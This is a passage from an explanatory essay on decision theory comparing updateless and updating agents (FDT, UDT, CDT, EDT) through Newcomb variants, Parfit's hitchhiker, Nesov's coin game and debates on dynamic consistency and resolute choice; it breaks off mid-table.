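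FDT is therefore updateless, but it also differs from CDT in what it allows a decision to affect. An updateless version of CDT would also leave the $1,000 behind, but it and FDT choose differently in a prisoner's dilemma between agents with identical source code. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Neither observes anything that could reveal the other's choice, so it makes no difference whether they update. Updateless CDT defects because changing one agent's policy has no physical effect on the other's, while FDT cooperates because both agents' choices depend on the same function.

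*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* also describes an updating version of FDT. It cooperates with its twin but takes both transparent boxes.

The formula for FDT selects one output for the current observation, as Dai's 2009 procedure does. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies. They add that the difference matters in some dilemmas with several agents, but not in any they discuss.

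### When policy selection does better

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that agents that select policies outperform agents that condition on their observations whenever the two methods disagree, because an agent selecting policies can always act as if it were conditioning, but not vice versa.

Let g be the mapping from each observation to the act an updating agent would choose after it. UDT1.1 includes g among the mappings it compares, so EU(f*) is at least as great as EU(g). An updating agent cannot always imitate f*, as Nesov's case shows.

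But EU uses the agent's prior, so the inequality shows only that selecting policies does at least as well in expectation under that prior. After tails, the agent that pays is $100 poorer than the one that refuses. It may also do worse on average if its prior is inaccurate. Suppose the agent thinks the coin is fair, but it lands heads once in 200 tosses. Paying then loses an average of $49.50 per toss, while refusing loses nothing. With these payoffs, paying is profitable on average only if the chance of heads is above 1 in 101.

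Soares and Fallenstein use an example in which the prior matters much less. A researcher who can predict an agent's behaviour from its source code has a computer virus that would cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once he deploys it, only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it. He deploys it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that conditions on the virus having been deployed would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays, and the researcher can foresee this. An agent with a policy of refusing never receives the demand.

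If the researcher's predictions are perfect, the agent that refuses loses nothing and the agent that pays always loses $100 million. The advantage of refusing doesn't depend on weighing a gain in one branch against a loss in another. Nesov's case requires that weighing, so the claim that the updateless agent "outperforms" is much more open to dispute there.

The mathematical argument also assumes that an agent's payoff depends on its policy and not on how it arrived at that policy. If someone gave a prize to every agent that conditionalises, an updateless agent could copy all their acts and still not win it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a problem unfair if it directly rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedures. They don't consider Newcomb's problem unfair, because the predictor responds to a forecast of the agent's act, whatever reasoning leads to that act.

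Comparing every policy is also impractical. An agent that will receive the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and then choose between two acts has 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. If separability holds, it can find the best policy with 1,024 separate comparisons, or wait for the answers and make only one comparison. Soares and Fallenstein accept that nobody could run a procedure that compares every policy. They want a precise definition of a good decision that practical methods could then approximate.

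### The missing account of logical links

To compute its choice, the agent needs a prior and a way to work out what else would be different if its policy were different. Where the prior comes from is a separate problem. Selecting policies does not by itself provide a way to work out those differences.

Soares and Fallenstein show this by changing the blackmail case. In their version, the researcher predicts the agent's choice from a copy of its original source code that he obtained earlier. An agent that selects policies but considers only physical effects still pays, because it thinks nothing it does now can affect what the copy does. To refuse, it has to recognise that the copy will make the same decision.

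One approach uses formal proofs to try to capture how outcomes depend on the agent's policy. The agent and its environment are both programs, so a procedure can go through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, look for a proof that some policy leads to it. The procedure selects the policy in the first proof it finds. It needs no separate method for locating copies of the agent, since any proof about the outcome already accounts for them.

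The procedure can go wrong because, in ordinary logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Consider a program that always outputs Low, in an environment where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the program doesn't output Med, and therefore that if it outputs Med, it gets 3. The procedure may then conclude that Med is the best policy.

This error can't occur when the procedure evaluates its own choice. If it proved that it would not select some policy, it could also prove that this policy led to the best outcome, and would then select it, contradicting the original proof. But the method requires a proof that a policy leads to a definite outcome, so it is unsuitable for environments that involve chance.

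Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by taking the dependency graph as given. They say that working out the dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, though they regard it as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be false, and that people can often tell when others are predicting them.

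*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* treats the gap as a more serious problem. A CDT agent could in principle learn what it needs from a randomised trial that assigns different acts to similar agents, and an updateless CDT agent could learn from one that assigns different decision rules. FDT needs to know what else would change if a mathematical function had a different output, and no one has described an experiment that would show this. The paper suggests that an updateless version of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT needs only the correlations between agents' decision rules and their results, and it seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

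## How good and bad news are valued once they arrive

If a decision problem states how an agent's policy affects a predictor's forecast, we don't need the missing account of logical links. The agent still has to decide how to value its news. Nesov's agent gets the bad news that it has lost a coin toss. An agent can also get good news and then be asked to give back part of the gain. Updating and updateless agents both expect more after good news and less after bad news, but they disagree about whether that change should affect what they do. To explain the disagreement, we need separate names for three quantities.

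### Posterior value, policy value and contribution

Let o be an observation and π a policy. The *posterior value* of π after o, E[U | o, π], is the utility an agent following π expects once it has observed o. This value rises with good news and falls with bad, but the policy value, V(π), is fixed before the news, so no observation can change it. The *contribution* of a branch is its prior probability multiplied by the posterior value there.

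A policy's contributions add up to its policy value:

V(π) = Σₒ P(o | π) × E[U | o, π]

This is the same breakdown by observation as in the doctor's case, except that the probability of o has to be its probability given π, because a predictor can make an observation more likely under one policy than under another. The doctor's patients test positive equally often whatever she plans to do about the result.

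The right-hand side is the average of the posterior values, weighted by the prior. An agent that keeps to one policy therefore can't expect its news to be good on average. Here are the figures for Nesov's case with a perfect Omega.

| Policy | Posterior value after tails | Posterior value after heads | Contribution of tails | Contribution of heads | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −100 | 10,000 | −50 | 5,000 | 4,950 |
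| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tails is bad news only for an agent that would pay. It lowers that agent's expected payoff by 5,050, and heads would have raised it by the same amount. An agent that would refuse has an expected payoff of zero both before and after the toss.

### The hitchhiker who has reached town

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which the agent already has the good outcome when she decides whether to pay for it. A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert and may die there. A driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him once they arrive. She has no money with her, and nothing will force her to pay later. Suppose he wants $1,000 and his forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time.

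*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) sets the value of dying in the desert at −$1,000,000. Valuing death at $0 and rescue at $1,000,000 is a little easier and doesn't affect any comparison, because it adds the same amount to every outcome.

| Policy | Chance of rescue | Posterior value after rescue | Contribution of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in town | 0.99 | 999,000 | 989,010 |
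| Refuse in town | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Being left in the desert contributes nothing under either policy, so the last column also gives the value of each policy. The updateless hitchhiker compares 989,010 with 10,000 and pays. If the updating hitchhiker gets to town, she compares 999,000 with 1,000,000 and keeps her money. But 99 times in 100, the driver predicts that she won't pay and leaves her in the desert.

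Rescue is much better news for the hitchhiker who would refuse to pay than for the one who would pay. The refuser's expectation rises by 990,000, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, while the payer's rises by only 9,990. The refuser's gain is larger because she had so little reason to expect rescue, so it isn't a reason to favour her policy.

How good does the driver have to be? If he is right with probability q, paying is worth 999,000q and refusing is worth 1,000,000(1 − q). These are equal when q = 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.025 per cent. In Nesov's case the corresponding figure was 50.5 per cent. Paying wins in either case if the extra chance of the prize, multiplied by the prize, exceeds the expected payment. For the hitchhiker this means

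(2q − 1) × 1,000,000 > q × 1,000

and for Nesov's agent, which can win only on heads and pays only on tails,

½ × (2q − 1) × 10,000 > ½ × 100

Both thresholds are close to one half because the prizes are so much larger than the payments. With a driver who is right 99 per cent of the time, paying remains the better policy until the price reaches about $989,900, almost everything that the rescue was worth. (This assumes a fixed price. A driver who first forecast how much she would pay, and charged accordingly, would pose a problem more like the blackmail case.)

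The two cases differ in which branch gives the agent a reason to pay, which can be seen from the branches' contributions but not from the policy values. After tails, Nesov's agent is in a branch that contributes −50 if it would pay and 0 if it would refuse, so its whole reason for paying comes from the heads branch. The hitchhiker's whole reason for paying comes from the branch she is in, because rescue is much more likely under the policy of paying and so contributes far more. If she updates, she ranks refusing above paying only because conditionalising on rescue removes the rescue probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Someone could therefore reasonably find her payment easier to accept than the payment to Omega, because she isn't giving anything up for the sake of a branch that didn't happen, except in the sense that she could have been left to die.

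### Why a low card is no use to Alice

The card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe also begins with good news, and the predictor in it is only another player. Alice, as before, loses p² dollars when Bob states a probability p that her card is high. Bob himself loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he thinks the probability of a high card is h, his expected loss is

(1 − h)p² + h(1 − p)²

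which is smallest when p = h, so he states what he believes.

When Alice draws a low card, she is tempted to show it because she would then lose nothing. But if she always hides her card, drawing a low one isn't good news, since she loses 25 cents with either card. If she updates, she shows her low cards, so she gets good news half the time but loses a dollar on every high card.

A compromise doesn't help her. Suppose that she hides every high card but only a fraction r of her low ones, and that Bob knows this. When he sees a hidden card, the probability that it is high is 1/(1 + r). He sees one in (1 + r)/2 of the rounds, so her average loss is

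(1 + r)/2 × 1/(1 + r)² = 1/(2(1 + r))

This falls steadily from 50 cents when r is 0 to 25 cents when r is 1. Every low card she shows makes her high cards easier to identify.

Bob has to be a better judge of character than the driver, though he needn't be infallible. Suppose he judges whether Alice always hides her card or shows low ones, is right with probability q, and trusts his judgment completely. If he mistakes a hider for someone who shows low cards, he takes any hidden card to be high, and she loses a dollar. A hider's average loss is therefore q × 0.25 + (1 − q) × 1. Someone who shows low cards loses only on high ones, when she loses a dollar if he reads her correctly and 25 cents if he doesn't. Her average loss is ½ × [q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.25]. Hiding is better only if q is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent. This threshold is much higher than the driver's because keeping the card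 secret doesn't save Alice much more than it costs her.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent might do one thing on seeing that the second box is full and another on seeing that it is empty. So it isn't precise enough to say, as people often do, that the predictor filled the second box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

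Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* describes an agent for which no predictor could follow this rule. The agent takes both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty. If the predictor fills the second box, she should have left it empty, and if she leaves it empty, she should have filled it. If the agent instead takes only the second box when it is full and both when it is empty, either choice by the predictor would be correct, so the rule doesn't determine which she should make.

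The predictor therefore has to ask what the agent would do after one particular observation. In the earlier version, she asks what it would do if it saw the million. She could instead ask what it would do if it saw an empty box, and fill the box if she predicts that it would still leave the $1,000. The table gives the policy values for both questions, again assuming her forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time.

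| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | She asks about a full box | She asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | 990,010 | 10,990 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | 10,010 | 990,990 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |

If the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the best policy is to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million and take it otherwise. If she asks about an empty box, the best policy is the reverse. An updateless agent looking at a full box therefore has to know which question the predictor asked before it can decide. An updating agent doesn't need to know, because it takes the extra $1,000 in every case.

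Yudkowsky and Soares call leaving the $1,000 precisely equivalent to paying Parfit's driver, and the figures support this if the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. A full box then corresponds to rescue, and leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying. Each outcome is worth exactly $1,000 more than its counterpart in the desert. The value of each policy is also $1,000 higher, at $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking it. The policies tie at the same accuracy in both problems, about 50.025 per cent.

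Many people would nonetheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the story about the boxes draws attention to the money left behind, while the hitchhiker's story draws attention to the death in the desert. They also think the moral overtones of the hitchhiker's case may make people more willing to pay. That seems right to me, because the driver has done the hitchhiker a favour. The predictor has done something similar for the agent by filling the box, but nobody feels that the agent owes the predictor $1,000.

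### When an agent would pay not to look

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, says the CDT and EDT agents choose as they do because both revise their plans when their situation changes. An EDT agent leaves the $1,000 while the second box is closed. Once it can see the contents, its choice no longer gives it evidence about them, so it takes both boxes.

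The EDT agent therefore does far worse when it can see what is in the boxes. The table gives average winnings when the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. In the transparent version, the prediction is about what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

| Agent | Second box closed | Second box transparent | Effect of seeing inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 11,000 | 11,000 | 0 |
| EDT | 990,000 | 11,000 | −979,000 |
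| Updateless | 990,000 | 990,010 | +10 |

An EDT agent offered the choice in advance should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for a closed box. Supporters of EDT point out that their agents end up richer than CDT agents in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that in the transparent version, this argument counts against both EDT and CDT.

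The updateless agent gains $10 on average from seeing inside, because once in a hundred times it finds the second box empty and takes the $1,000. A policy of ignoring what it saw would have earned $990,000 on average, the same as with a closed box. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT agents never give information a negative expected value. This needs a proviso, since a predictor could leave the second box empty for anyone who looks, and then an updateless agent should look away too. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that when someone acquires information, other people's responses can make people worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that the harm then comes from the predictor's response to the looking, not from what the agent learns.

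Good's theorem doesn't cover this EDT agent, because the theorem assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on the act. But an agent can avoid free evidence even without a predictor. Besides the unmarked clock, Ahmed and Salow give an example based on a pattern of preferences named after the economist Maurice Allais. A lottery draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the gambles pay these amounts in millions of dollars.

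| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because A and B are the same as C and D, except that A and B each pay an extra million on the last 89 tickets.

Suppose someone with these preferences can find out, before choosing, whether the ticket is above 11. If it is, her choice makes no difference. If it isn't, A becomes the same gamble as C, and B the same as D. If she then prefers the sure million, she will take B where she had wanted A. If she prefers to gamble, she will take C where she had wanted D. So in one of the two choices, finding out can only lead her away from the gamble she preferred beforehand, and she would pay a dollar not to be told.

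The usual argument that she is irrational is that a cunning bookie could charge her for a gamble she could have had for nothing. Ahmed and Salow report several replies without endorsing any of them. One is that there are no such bookies, and another is that she could avoid them if there were. Some philosophers also reply that she never had the option of getting D for nothing, because after looking she would not have chosen it. Ahmed and Salow conclude only that these preferences are not obviously irrational, which is enough to make Good's theorem less of a platitude than it looks.

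Their own advice, to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, holds in both examples. They call this *Conditionality*, and "depend" covers every possible pattern, including doing the same thing whatever the answer is. The principle is therefore hard to dispute, because having more plans to choose from can't make an agent do worse by its own lights. Deriving Good's advice to look first from Conditionality requires two further premises. The first is that every observation completely answers some question, which is false in the clock example. The second is that choosing after learning the answer leads to the same result as choosing a plan for each answer beforehand, which the Allais preferences violate.

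Ahmed and Salow don't discuss EDT or predictors, but the EDT agent with the transparent boxes has the same problem as the person with the Allais preferences. It learns for certain whether the box is full, and then departs from the plan it would have chosen beforehand. An updateless agent can accept the offer to look because it will still follow the plan after looking. In the lottery, too, anyone who kept to her plan could look for free and still take D. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge in a footnote that their example assumes a rational agent foresees its later preferences and acts on that forecast, an assumption the philosopher Edward McClennen rejects.

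### What an updateless agent can believe and regret

An updateless hitchhiker who reaches town knows that she is safe and that the driver can't send her back to the desert. She can be as relieved as anyone. She doesn't need to believe that the payment keeps her alive, or even that she owes it. An updating hitchhiker would also pay if she cared enough about honesty or gratitude to give up $1,000 for them. The updateless hitchhiker pays because paying has the higher policy value, and arriving in town hasn't changed that.

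She may disagree with an updating hitchhiker about what would have happened if she had been going to refuse to pay. A CDT agent thinks she would still be in town, with $1,000 more. An FDT agent thinks the driver would probably have predicted her refusal and left her behind. They can disagree about this while agreeing on everything that has actually happened to her.

Bad news is harder for the theory to accommodate. UDT allows an agent to be disappointed when Nesov's coin lands tails, to wish it had landed heads, and to admit that an agent that refuses to pay after tails ends up $100 ahead of it. But if it took this as proof that it had chosen badly, it would be counting the same $100 twice, since the policy value already includes the loss as a contribution of −50.

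Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, separates regret about one's circumstances from regret about one's way of making decisions. His example is a gene that makes people both chew gum and develop fatal throat abscesses, although chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die of abscesses and 99 per cent of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Someone who has the gene and chews gum can expect to do much worse than most people who don't chew gum. She may well wish she had different genes, but she has no reason to wish she made decisions differently, because without the gum she would be in even more danger. Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively inconsistent only if it wishes it had a different decision procedure.

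The updateless agent can apply this distinction to the coin, and regret its luck without regretting its policy. But this defense is weaker for the agent than for the gum-chewer. She made the best choice available to someone with her genes, whereas after tails the agent would have $100 more if it had been disposed to refuse. Whether it should wish for that disposition depends on whether it judges the wish by the prior or the posterior, which is what it and the updating agent disagree about. Judging by the prior, it has no reason to regret its policy, but an updating agent judges by the posterior and will think it should regret its policy rather than its luck.

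The agent has most to regret when the prediction is about what it would do on seeing an empty box. Its best policy is then to leave the $1,000 if the second box is empty and take both boxes if it is full, which earns $1,001,000 in 99 cases out of 100. In the remaining case, it sees an empty box and knows that the predictor has made a mistake, that it won't get the million and that there is $1,000 in front of it. Under UDT, it still leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. In the Bomb case, the same reasoning leads to an agent's death.

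## The argument that ignoring other branches is inconsistent over time

An updateless agent can end up in a branch where its policy causes it a large loss and no gain. An updating agent avoids that, but defenders of UDT think it has a worse problem, because it can foresee that it will act against a plan it now prefers. To see the objection, suppose someone tells an updating agent about Nesov's game before the toss.

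1. Before the toss, the updating agent values the policy of paying at 4,950 and the policy of refusing at 0, so it prefers to pay if the coin lands tails.
2. After tails, it values paying at −100 and refusing at 0, so it prefers to refuse.
3. Its tastes are the same at both times, and it has made no mistake in its arithmetic or its use of the evidence.
4. Since it can foresee all this, it must either expect to abandon the plan it prefers or spend money to stop itself.
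5. A method of choosing that puts an agent in this position, with constant tastes and no mistakes, is defective.

The first two premises only restate the two sums. The claim about constant tastes is less secure, because ignoring a branch looks a little like ceasing to care about it. Defenders of updating mostly reject the last premise, arguing that a choice should depend only on what the agent knows when choosing.

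### What the agent would pay to bind itself

Suppose that before the toss the agent can pay $1,000 for a device that will hand over the $100 if Omega asks for it. Omega takes the device into account when it makes its prediction.

| Agent | After tails | After heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating, without the device | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Updating, with the device | −$1,100 | $9,000 | $3,950 |
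| Updateless | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |

The updating agent buys the device, and would buy it at any price below $4,950. It ends up $1,000 poorer than the updateless agent whichever way the coin lands.

The updating agent's behavior is therefore harder to defend with the device than in the original game. Without the device, the updating agent is $100 ahead after tails, and anyone who thinks it has done worse must weigh one branch against the other. With the device, no such weighing is needed, because both agents give up the same $100 on tails and receive the same $10,000 on heads, but the updating agent has also paid for a device it wouldn't have needed if it could keep to its plan. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, counts fees like this as a kind of money pump, a way of draining money from people by exploiting their own preferences.

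Binding itself may cost nothing, and an agent that signs a contract with a large enough penalty for refusing gets the full 4,950. But it still relies on an outside arrangement to make it do what it already thinks best. It can be rational to buy a lock, but a lock protects people from burglars, who don't share their aims, rather than from their own later choices.

### Plans that an agent can choose but not carry out

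Schwarz (2021) defines dynamic consistency more exactly in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a discussion of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. A plan is *rationally choosable* if it would be a rational choice in a hypothetical problem where the options are all the possible plans. It is *rationally implementable* if, at each point where the agent has to act, the agent could rationally choose what the plan prescribes there. Dynamic consistency requires that a plan be choosable if and only if it is implementable. For an updating agent in Nesov's game, the plan of paying is choosable but not implementable, and the plan of refusing is implementable but not choosable.

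Schwarz finds that CDT agents can fail this test even when no news arrives. In Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance example, the transparent box is empty, and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. Before anyone opens the closed box, the agent must also bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

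| Plan | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever she predicted, the last plan pays more than the first, and the second pays more than the third. A CDT agent that made both choices together would therefore never bet that she was right. But if it chooses in stages, it has already chosen its boxes when it bets and is almost certain that she predicted that choice, so it bets that she was right. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the agent takes one box, makes that bet and expects $125.

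Binding itself to a plan would harm this agent if it could also decide how many boxes to take by tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee. If it settles both choices at once, the only plan it can rationally choose is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. If it chooses in stages, it gets $125.

Schwarz doubts that the inconsistency is a flaw, because an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future choices like someone else's. Two prisoners who both defect would each be better off if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone, and nobody thinks this makes either of them irrational.

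This only partly helps the updating agent in Nesov's game. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* covers only cases where no relevant news arrives between the choices, which excludes the lost coin toss. In Newcomb Insurance the agent can also say that it does better without the power to bind itself, whereas in Nesov's game that power raises its expected payoff from 0 to 4,950. The point about control still applies, because the agent before the toss doesn't control what it will do after tails. Whether that excuses the conflict depends on how far one is willing to think of an agent at two times as two agents.

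### News and impatience

Most research on time inconsistency concerns impatience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever it is time to save, prefers one more small indulgence. The usual explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value a person places on a reward rises very steeply as it gets close.

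Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by 1 + 0.2 × the number of days until it arrives. They can have $60 in ten days or $100 in fifteen. Today the $60 is worth 60/3 = 20 to them and the $100 is worth 100/4 = 25, so they plan to wait for the $100. Ten days later the $60 is worth 60 and the $100 is worth 100/2 = 50, so they take the $60.

They have learned nothing except that ten days have passed. The psychiatrist George Ainslie defines impulsiveness as a temporary preference for an option that is poorer by the person's usual standards, without new information about its value. By that definition, the updating agent that refuses to pay Omega isn't impulsive, because it has learned how the coin landed and its new preference will last.

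Because the preference lasts, one well-known argument for sticking to plans doesn't apply. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that a rational planner takes seriously how it will see matters once the plan is over, and so normally avoids changes of plan that it will regret, as a person who never saves will regret it in old age. But the updating agent won't regret refusing Omega, because it will still be glad that it kept its $100.

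People rightly change their minds when they learn something, but the agent's plan in Nesov's game already covered what to do if the coin landed tails, so its new information is a weaker defence than it seems. If a doctor plans to treat a patient only if a test is positive, she is following her plan when she treats the patient after a positive result. The updating agent also considered tails in advance and concluded that it should pay in that case, but when the coin lands tails it refuses, even though it has learned nothing that the plan didn't allow for.

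### Has the agent stopped caring about heads?

If the news was already part of the plan, perhaps the agent's tastes have changed after all. An agent can ignore a branch by setting either its probability or its utility to zero. One agent might think heads is impossible, while another still gives it a probability of 0.5 but no longer cares what happens there. Both refuse to pay Omega, and both make the same side bets. Neither would pay a cent for a ticket that pays only on heads, and both would pay almost a dollar for one that pays a dollar on tails.

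In Dai's program, the weights of one half measure how much the agent cares about each run. Conditioning on tails therefore changes the agent's utility function by reducing the weight on the heads run from one half to zero.

An agent normally has good reason to resist changes to what it cares about. Someone saving to build a school would not take a pill that made them indifferent to schools, because they know the school would then never be built. If updating works like the pill, an agent that cares about both branches before the toss has the same kind of reason to prevent itself from updating.

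But the doctor has no reason to resist updating, because updating carries out her plan. Updating frustrates an agent's earlier aims only where separability fails, as it does in Nesov's game. The updating agent can also reply that it would value $10,000 on heads as much as before, but now knows there is no such $10,000. On the everyday distinction between beliefs and tastes, that reply is fair, and the premise that the agent's tastes stay constant still holds. Someone who follows Dai in treating the weights as degrees of caring should give up that premise, but can then object that the agent lets its goals change when it could have protected them.

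### Hammond and Machina on the branches left behind

Economists had been arguing about forgone branches for twenty years before Nesov's post. Their dispute began with people who don't maximise expected utility, and in particular with those who violate the *independence axiom*. Let P, Q and R be lotteries and α a probability above zero. The axiom requires that anyone who prefers P to Q also prefer

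αP + (1 − α)R to αQ + (1 − α)R

where αP + (1 − α)R means a chance α of playing P and otherwise playing R. R is what the person gets in the other branch, so the ranking of P and Q in one branch must not depend on what the other branch holds. Economists call preferences of this kind separable. That is a condition on tastes, whereas separability in the doctor's case was a condition on payoffs.

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond connected the independence axiom with time consistency. Etchart-Vincent restates his theorem for agents whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and who treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. When such an agent also evaluates only what lies ahead, it is time-consistent if and only if it satisfies independence.

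The Allais preferences described earlier violate independence, because the person's choice between the gamble and the sure million on tickets 1 to 11 depends on what the higher tickets pay. If she learns that the number is 11 or lower and then considers only the outcomes still possible, she has to abandon one of her two plans.

Hammond regarded looking only ahead as a principle of rationality, so he blamed the preferences. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected that principle instead. He argued that people who violate independence never treated the branches as separate, so it makes no sense to demand that they forget a branch once it is closed. If they remember what the higher tickets would have paid, they can carry out both plans.

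His best-known example is a mother with one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the gift outright. She answers that he has had his chance. She still takes into account the branch in which he would have won, although it didn't happen.

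Hammond's framework can accommodate the mother's preference. According to a summary of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret and the decision process itself, must be included in the description of the consequences. "Abigail gets the gift after a fair toss" is then a different consequence from "Abigail gets the gift because her mother chose her", and the mother can refuse a second toss while looking only ahead. But with enough redescription, no pattern of choice would count as a violation of independence. Redescription also doesn't help in Nesov's case unless we change the agent's tastes, because the agent is stipulated to care only about the money.

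The updateless agent resembles the mother in counting a branch that didn't happen, but its attitude to risk is ordinary. It values a policy by a probability-weighted average, so its preferences between policies satisfy independence. The updating agent also satisfies independence, and it looks only ahead. By Hammond's theorem, such an agent is time-consistent in decision trees where the payoffs in each branch are fixed whatever the agent would do in the others. Nesov's game falls outside the theorem because Omega's reward on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. Machina defends people with unusual preferences about ordinary lotteries, but in Nesov's game it is the lottery that is unusual. A defence of Machina therefore isn't yet a defence of UDT, although both hold that a rational agent may take account of a branch that is closed.

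### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Agents differ in how they handle conflicts with their later selves. A *naive* chooser (Etchart-Vincent says "myopic") takes whatever looks best at each moment and doesn't anticipate changing its mind. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its later choices, discards the plans it won't carry out, and takes the best of the rest. A *resolute* chooser, which McClennen defends in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), adopts the best plan and then carries it out.

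Etchart-Vincent illustrates naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers with Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens without wrecking his ship. A naive Ulysses sails close to listen and hits the rocks. A sophisticated one keeps away and never hears the song, while a resolute one listens for a while and then sails on. In the story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast, so he hears the song and survives as the resolute chooser does, but with outside help.

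Suppose that Omega announces its game before the toss and charges $1,000 to enter.

| Chooser | Value it puts on the game | What it does | Average result after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4,950 | Enters, then refuses on tails | −$1,000 |
| Sophisticated, unable to bind itself | 0 | Stays out | $0 |
| Sophisticated, with the $1,000 device | 3,950 | Enters, and the device pays on tails | $2,950 |
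| Resolute | 4,950 | Enters, and pays on tails | $3,950 |

The naive chooser is certain to lose its $1,000, because it refuses to pay on tails, and Omega foresees this and gives it nothing on heads. The sophisticated chooser never departs from a plan it has adopted. Etchart-Vincent calls this behavioural consistency and thinks it is too weak, since the plan may be a poor second best. She ranks resolute choice higher as an ideal but is less sure that people are capable of it. In the few experiments she cites, people mostly considered only what lay ahead and regularly departed from their earlier plans.

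McClennen argues for resolution by treating an agent's successive selves as partners who gain by cooperating. His argument works well for the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, but if you know that you won't drink it, you can hardly intend to. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier think that a rational agent forms the intention and then drinks. Many people find that absurd, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but the agent who drinks does have the million. Parfit's hitchhiker is in much the same position when she pays the driver.

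As Etchart-Vincent reports it, McClennen's account makes sticking to an earlier plan feasible if both the earlier and the later self can expect to benefit from it. Nesov's agent doesn't meet this condition after the coin lands tails. Before the toss, it benefits from a policy of paying, but once it has seen tails, it loses $100 and gains nothing from cooperating with its earlier self. An appeal to its own interest therefore won't persuade it to pay.

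McClennen has a more general reason for rejecting the usual exploitation arguments. *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* identifies two premises that he questions, Plan Reduction and Separability. Roughly, Plan Reduction is the premise that a plan is worth exactly as much as the single lottery it amounts to, and Separability is the premise that an agent partway through a plan should choose as if its problem had just begun. An updateless agent accepts Plan Reduction but denies Separability. It also needs no willpower to pay, because it ranks acts by policy value and that ranking is the same after tails as before.

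### A request on both sides of the coin

In the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, a variant of Nesov's game, the agent gains by paying however the coin lands. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent the result and asks for $100 in either case. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
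|---|---|---|
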